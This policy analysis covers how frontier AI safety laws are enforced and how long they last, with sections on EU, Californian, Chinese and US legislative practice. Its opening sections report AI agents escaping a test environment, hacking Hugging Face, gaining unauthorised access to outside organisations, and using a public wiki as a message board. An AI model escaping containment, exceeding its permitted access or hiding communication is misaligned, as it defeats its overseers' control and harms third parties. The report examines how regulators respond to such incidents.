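Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has used its powers mainly to gather information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 companies received requests, and that most of them were not already talking to the Office informally.

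The Office soon faced a harder test when OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, urged the Office to use its powers more actively and complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. On 5 September OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board.

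Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. As Cornelißen notes, the date matters because the Act forbids undue delay. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI complied or whether the Commission overlooked a late report. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

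By mid-October the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. It considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests to Anthropic followed an incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

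Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties for AI models apply to those on the EU market, but a company may be testing a model it has not yet released. If the Act does not cover such tests, stricter enforcement will not help, and legislators would have to change the law.

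The Office can fine a company for breaking the safety duties or for giving misleading or incomplete answers. Before it orders a company to fix a problem, it normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Office does not appear to have announced any fine or corrective order against a model developer by early December.

This is still weak evidence of how strict the Office will be. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission did not issue its first fine under it until December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. By that standard, an AI Act fine within four months would have been surprisingly fast. If the Office has still imposed no penalty by the end of 2028 despite further serious incidents, the case that it is too lenient will be much stronger.

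### California sues OpenAI without relying visibly on SB 53

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted more aggressively than the AI Office. His department opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more generally.

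Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In the complaint, he also accused the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

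The publicly reported legal claims rest on older law. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports allegations that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and created a public nuisance, a long-standing legal term for conduct that harms the community. The article does not mention SB 53, and no penalty under that statute had become public by early December.

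SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack, a break-in at another company that hurt nobody, might not qualify. Bonta could still use SB 53 if OpenAI had failed to follow its published safety framework, but the fine would be at most $1 million per violation. A nuisance case can also lead to a court order that makes the company change its conduct.

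The lawsuit suggests that California is being tough on developers, so the lack of SB 53 cases is not good evidence of leniency. If SB 53 were repealed, the state could still use nuisance law against developers, but that law applies mostly after something has gone wrong and does not require anyone to publish a safety framework in advance.

Better evidence should arrive in 2027. From 1 January that year, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish yearly summaries of the incident reports it receives, without naming companies, and the attorney general to do the same for whistleblower reports. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record because their laws have not taken effect.

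### Long tolerance and sudden campaigns in China

Enforcement of a law can vary widely while its text stays the same, as it did with China's merger rules. Since 2008 the Anti-Monopoly Law has required companies to report large mergers before completing them. Internet companies often did not, and regulators tolerated this for more than a decade. In December 2020 the market regulator fined Alibaba and two other companies 500,000 yuan each for old deals they had never reported. It fined dozens more in 2021, before legislators amended the law.

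Chinese regulators have also enforced AI rules in campaigns. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and its targets included services that had skipped the compulsory filing. By June the agency reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products. The filing duty had existed since August 2023, so some companies had evidently ignored it for well over a year. Smaller services may escape attention between campaigns, but the best-known chatbots cannot easily launch without officials noticing.

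It is hard to measure how uneven the treatment is, because the authorities publish lists of services that have filed but not a full record of inspections, warnings and private instructions to companies. Most publicly known cases concern banned content, fraud or personal data. There is no comparable record for frontier safety duties, because China has not imposed a specific binding duty on catastrophic risk.

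### Who can act when officials do not

The safeguards against weak enforcement vary considerably.

| System | Courts | Private suits | Whistleblowers | Legislative oversight | Enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Rarely make an agency enforce a rule | Few people can show the necessary injury | Protection depends on the statute | Hearings, budgets and GAO decisions | Usually one agency |
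| California SB 53 | Decide cases that the attorney general brings | Only employees who suffer retaliation | Staff who manage catastrophic risks have legal protection; large developers need an anonymous channel | Hearings and budgets | The attorney general |
| EU duties on models | Can review the Commission's decisions and fines | None under the Act itself | Legal protection from retaliation; a confidential channel to the AI Office | Parliament can question the Commission or dismiss it by a two-thirds vote | The Commission |
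| China's generative AI measures | Companies can challenge penalties | None to make a regulator act | Anyone who uses a service can report violations | The legislature inspects how agencies enforce laws | Several national agencies and their local offices |

Whistleblowers matter most for duties about what happens inside a company. An outsider can see that a developer has not published a framework, but employees may be the only ones who know that it has stopped following one. The AI Office also has channels for public complaints and for companies that build products on other developers' models. None of these channels lets a complainant force the Office to act, since the AI Act says that the Commission "may" impose fines.

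New EU liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, will help people claim compensation for death, injury or property damage caused by defective software. They could make a developer more careful even if the Commission did nothing, but they would not help much against a danger that has not yet injured anyone.

The EU's main weakness here is its reliance on a single enforcer for the AI Act's duties on models. National authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor share enforcement of the Act as a whole, Xinhua reported, but only the Commission enforces the duties on models. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, after holding the fine back for several days when its trade commissioner objected, according to press reports. Outside pressure could similarly delay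 a fine on a model developer under the AI Act, and no national regulator could impose it instead.

If California's attorney general does not act, the attorney general of Illinois or New York will soon be able to do so under a similar law. Each can enforce only their own state's law, but the same few developers operate in all three states, so a company would avoid enforcement only if all three attorneys general chose not to act.

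## Do rules with more veto players last longer, and is that always desirable?

Rules with more veto players tend to change less, but only if those players want different things. A rule can also remain in force after it stops being effective, because frontier safety duties depend on details, such as computing thresholds, that can go out of date within a few years.

### How veto players hold a law in place

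*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) distinguishes institutional veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a coalition government. A chamber that decides by majority vote counts as one player.

A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the current law. Suppose a state makes AI developers wait 60 days between finishing their safety tests and releasing a model. The governor and the two chambers of the legislature each have an ideal wait, and each favors any change that brings the wait closer to that ideal.

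| Veto player | Ideal wait | Waits it prefers to the present 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 20 days | 0 to 59 days |
| Senate | 40 days | 21 to 59 days |
| Governor | 55 days | 51 to 59 days |

If the two chambers alone had to agree, they could cut the wait to anything from 21 to 59 days. An Assembly that controlled the wording would propose 21 days, the closest it could get to its ideal. If the governor must sign too, the shortest wait that all three prefer to the present law is 51 days, which reduces the largest possible cut from 39 days to nine.

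A governor who shared the Senate's ideal of 40 days would make the law no harder to change, because the governor would accept every wait that the Senate accepts. A governor who wanted 70 days would prevent any change, since both chambers want a shorter wait and the governor wants a longer one. *Veto Players*, a later book by Tsebelis, therefore links stability to both the number of players and the ideological distance between them.

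How long a law lasts also depends on where it stands relative to what the veto players want. If the wait were 90 days, the Assembly, the Senate and the original governor would all prefer any wait from 21 to 89 days. Having three veto players does little to protect a law that all of them find too strict. Colorado's AI Act had three veto players, but by 2026 the governor and large majorities in both chambers preferred a milder law.

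### How long American laws last

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) examines what determines how long significant acts of Congress go without amendment. It considers whether control of government was split between the parties when an act passed, how far the House and Senate disagreed, and what courts and later politicians did. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones.

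Tsebelis was concerned with the players who must agree to a change, while Maltzman and Shipan found an effect of the players who agreed to the original law. Their result can therefore be consistent with his theory, even though it seems to contradict it. A compromise can leave several parties wanting to reopen it. Maltzman and Shipan also counted amendments that strengthened a law. A federal frontier statute that needed 60 senators would be a compromise of this kind, so we should expect later Congresses to amend it, either to strengthen or to weaken it.

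In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end or shrink as the partisan make-up of Congress grew less like that of the Congress that created them. Most of these programmes spend public money, so opponents can try to cut them in each year's budget. A duty on developers costs the government little and continues without a yearly vote, although the office that enforces it needs funding.

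The political scientist Jordan Ragusa tracked when Congress formally repealed any provisions of the landmark laws it passed between 1951 and 2006. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, he reported that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls. The risk is about 25% lower when party control of a later Congress is divided, and about 20% lower when the party that passed the law still controls at least one chamber.

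A repeal in these data can be trivial. In 2010 Ragusa estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision of the Affordable Care Act if Republicans won only the House. They did, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a requirement that many Democrats also disliked, which made businesses file tax forms for suppliers they paid more than $600.

Ragusa and Nate Birkhead later catalogued major repeals from 1877 to 2012. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes their survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. Congress was most likely to repeal laws when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently regained power after a long time in the minority. When Republicans took over Congress in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by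 208%. A wider gap between the House and the Senate made repeal less likely, as Tsebelis would predict.

Unified control of government removes a veto player, but Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, calls it "only a weak predictor of repeal success". He and Birkhead sorted 60 years of bills into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. A repeal gives legislators little to bargain over, whereas a party creating a law can trade favours and adjust the text until it has a majority.

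These studies cover Congress, while the frontier safety statutes come from states whose legislatures have no filibuster. If the ten-year pattern did apply to California's SB 53, its risk of repeal would peak around 2035. The data offer little evidence about the first months after a law passes, which is when New York rewrote its RAISE Act. Ragusa's count of formal repeals also would not include a decision to stop enforcing a law.

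State policies can last much longer than these partisan contests suggest. In *How long do policy changes matter?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared more than 800 policies that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, on either side, in US state referendums since 1900. Chance largely decides votes that close, so the comparison resembles an experiment. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed.

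The best explanation was that people stopped paying attention after the vote. Policies were less likely to last if they had attracted more news coverage or directly affected more people, and there were signs that the same was true of policies open to negotiation, such as tax rates. Frontier AI is unlikely to drop out of the news soon, and legislators can adjust a computing threshold as easily as a tax rate. I would therefore be wrong to apply the 80% figure to SB 53.

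More veto players do not always mean less change. *Divided We Reform?*, a working paper on US states between 1978 and 2010, reports that states were about 25% more likely to adopt welfare reforms under divided government than under unified government. The result held in an analysis of close elections. One explanation is that governors and legislators from rival parties compete to produce reforms. They might do the same with AI, which is a popular subject for bills.

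A law can also survive while losing important parts. Scheffler (2024) describes provisions of the Affordable Care Act that Congress or the courts later removed or cut back, some before they took effect. He attributes this partly to trade-offs between enacting a law and entrenching it. The act's tax on expensive employer health plans, for example, was due to start in 2018. Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in December 2019, before any employer had paid.

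### Does the EU dismantle its own laws?

Researchers long assumed that the EU could hardly cut its own policies, because so many governments and institutions have to agree. Gravey and Jordan (*Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, 2016) tested this on 19 environmental laws that politicians had openly targeted for cuts between 1992 and 2014. They compared successive versions of each law and recorded, for each of 47 reforms, whether the law's instruments, such as pollution limits and reporting duties, had grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

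Sixteen of the 19 laws were cut in some way, but cuts were less common than either expansion or no change. About 12% of the recorded outcomes for the number of instruments were removals, and cuts to the instruments' scope or strictness were rarer. The sample excluded targeted laws that legislators had not yet reformed, so these figures may overstate how often attempts to cut laws succeed.

Gravey and Jordan gave every change the same weight, which makes it hard to tell whether a revision weakened a law or simplified it. The 2006 revision of the bathing water directive removed 26 instruments, including limits on acidity and phenols, kept six and added ten. It also focused testing on two kinds of bacteria that indicate sewage, which arguably protects swimmers better. A future revision of the AI Act could likewise remove outdated paperwork and add a more useful test.

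Gravey and Jordan, in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, used documents and 17 interviews to explain why attempts to make large cuts to EU policy had failed up to 2016. Many early promises of cuts were symbolic, and later campaigns could not build a big enough coalition. Public opposition stopped one attempt, when the Commission reviewed two laws protecting birds and habitats. More than 500,000 people sided with environmental groups in the consultation, and in December 2016 the Commission declared the laws fit for purpose.

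The same two researchers noticed that the Commission was moving from resisting cuts to supporting them. They warned that this would leave only the Parliament and the greener governments to defend existing laws. Later events support their warning. The European Commission counts twelve omnibus proposals between January 2025 and June 2026, while the EU's diplomatic service counted ten. Avosetta's *Evolution in EU environmental law* reports that the EU adopted hardly any new environmental legislation between January 2025 and April 2026 and tried to soften existing measures.

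The procedure still involved the same three institutions, but one of them now wanted something different. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, noted that the Commission had reopened some recently adopted laws despite having little experience of how they worked. The AI Act was one of the EU's newest major laws when the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, so the record from 1992 to 2014 probably makes the Act look more durable than it is. Lenschow (2020) advises scholars to watch implementing measures and enforcement, where shifts are harder to see than in the text of a law.

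### Who would defend a frontier safety duty?

A law can create its own defenders, an effect that political scientists call policy feedback. Lowande and Poznansky give the classic example of Social Security, the US pension programme, whose tens of millions of beneficiaries resist attempts to undo it. Similarly, if a president opens part of the sea to drilling, the oil companies that invest there will fight a later ban. But new rigs may anger people who use the beaches, so feedback can also strengthen a policy's opponents.

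Ragusa relied on this effect when he predicted that two of President Biden's spending laws, which subsidised chip factories and clean energy, would probably survive the Congress elected in 2024. Much of the money went to Republican districts. He was half right. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%, but the same budget law ended or phased out many of the clean-energy credits, even though eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal them prematurely.

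Frontier safety duties subsidise nobody, and the few companies with most to gain from repeal are also the best organised. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that the policies in his data had gained support over time, even though many had been in force for decades.

Compliance spending could still turn some companies into supporters of the rules. A developer that already pays for safety tests has reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. In January 2025, companies in other industries, including Unilever, Nestlé and Mars, urged the Commission not to reopen the EU's sustainability laws. They argued that investment depends on predictable rules, but the EU cut the laws back anyway.

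There is little evidence of this effect among AI developers so far. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, so the cost of complying cannot explain the endorsement, and the company's own federal bill would override some state laws. This suggests that Anthropic supports safety duties in general and is less attached to a particular statute. Compliance costs are also small for such large companies, and money already spent on a safety framework gives a developer no reason to oppose a repeal that would save it money next year.

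Auditors are more promising defenders, because they earn money only as long as the duty exists. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American public companies pay outside auditors to check their internal financial controls, and large companies still have to. Regulators kept postponing the requirement for the smallest companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010, before they ever had to comply. If Illinois's audits start on time, a small industry will have an interest in keeping them, but that industry may never develop if the legislature postpones them.

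### When a durable rule becomes a bad one

Thresholds based on computing power become less useful as developers learn to get the same performance with less of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

If that pace continued from January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, the compute needed would halve 4.5 times by January 2029. A developer could then match a model that had taken 10^26 operations with about 4.4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The new model would not be among the most capable in 2029, but if the 2026 model could help someone make a biological weapon, the new one could too. A company that trained only models of this size would have no duties under the California, New York or Illinois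 laws.

Congress has left outdated definitions in place for decades. A 1986 privacy law lets investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because few people then stored messages on a provider's computers for that long. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

Veto players can protect a weak rule as firmly as a strong one. If the law in the earlier example required a wait of 30 days, the Assembly, which wants 20, would block a longer wait, and the Senate, which wants 40, would block a shorter one. The law would stay at 30 days even if new evidence showed that testers needed 60, unless it changed what one of the chambers wanted.

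A weak law can be hard to replace, as happened with American chemical safety. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let tens of thousands of chemicals stay on the market without new tests. In 1991 an appeals court threw out most of a ban on asbestos that regulators had spent ten years preparing. The decision made the act almost useless against existing chemicals, yet Congress did not overhaul it until 2016. A weak federal AI statute that permanently overrode state laws could last just as long, and states could not make up for its weakness with laws of their own.

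Barriers to repeal can also affect what legislators write. *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* (Stephenson, 2013) models two parties competing to make laws. When repeal is easy, the party in power has a reason to compromise, because its opponents are less likely to undo a moderate law. When repeal is hard, a party that briefly has full control has more reason to push through an extreme law. Adding veto players also makes full control rarer, and Stephenson concludes that either effect can dominate. The model doesn't measure how often each does, but it gives supporters of frontier duties a reason for caution, since the party that wins full control may be the one that wants no duties.

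### Can a legislature bind its successors?

A legislature could try to go further and require later legislatures to win, for example, a two-thirds vote to repeal a duty. Lawyers call this entrenchment, and most American lawyers think such a clause has no force in an ordinary statute. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule disagreed in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), arguing that nothing in the US Constitution forbids the practice and that legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, such as by borrowing money and signing contracts. In their view, entrenchment is another way to make a credible long-term commitment, and legislators have reasons to use it sparingly.

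John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) that entrenchment is unconstitutional and undemocratic. If a majority that is about to lose an election can protect its laws from the winners, voters lose much of their power to change policy. By contrast, a government that inherits debt has less money to spend but keeps its full power to make and repeal laws.

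The Supreme Court repeated in 2012 that one Congress cannot bind a later one. Congress has also ignored its own attempt to bind later Congresses. The Affordable Care Act created a board to limit Medicare spending and allowed Congress to abolish it only through a special resolution passed in 2017 by three fifths of the members of each chamber. Congress missed that deadline and abolished the board in February 2018 through an ordinary budget law. The House passed that law by 240 votes to 186, 21 votes short of three fifths of its members.

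Posner and Vermeule are right that governments sometimes need to make lasting promises, for example to people who lend them money or save for a pension. Frontier AI is a poor subject for such promises because its definitions go out of date quickly, and because a majority friendly to the industry could entrench a ban on state safety laws as easily as its opponents could entrench a safety duty. California's constitution lets voters bind the legislature through a ballot initiative.

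### Sunsets, reviews and delegated detail

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to reconsider outdated rules, but it also means the law lapses if they cannot agree. Suppose the 60-day wait in the earlier example expired, so that developers would not have to wait at all unless a new law passed. The Assembly, whose ideal is 20 days, would rather have no wait than one of 40 days or more, so it would block renewal of the 60-day wait. The longest wait all three players would accept is 39 days. Without the sunset clause, the same players could not have cut the wait below 51 days.

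A law with a sunset clause can lapse even when almost everyone supports it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that made high-risk chemical plants protect themselves against terrorists. One senator, Rand Paul, objected to passing the extension quickly, the Senate left for its summer break, and the programme expired. Sunsets suit concessions to industry better than safety duties, because a stalemate then strengthens the rules. Colorado's grace period for companies that break its AI law ends automatically in 2030, and under the June draft of the Great American AI Act the ban on state laws would have expired after three years.

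A review clause is safer because the law stays in force whatever the reviewers find. The AI Act as passed in 2024 required the Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. California's yearly reviews of SB 53's definitions suit the pace of AI development better, but legislators can ignore them. Reviews also give opponents a regular chance to ask for cuts. Supporters of the EU's nature laws did well in the review of those laws partly because they could mobilise half a million people, which supporters of frontier model evaluations probably could not do.

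The fastest way to keep technical details current is to write the duty into the law and let an agency adjust the threshold, so that an update needs one decision instead of a new statute. The agency can also use this power to exempt companies, and the FRONTIER Act would allow its thresholds to change only in ways that do so. A better clause would let officials raise or lower a threshold, require them to publish their evidence, and keep the old figure in force until the new one took effect.

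The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, also makes some changes easier than others. Countries can change the timetable for phasing out chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote that binds them all, and they have used this procedure several times to speed up the phase-out. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A frontier safety law could let an agency update the list of tests that developers must run, but require a legislative vote to abolish the duty to test.
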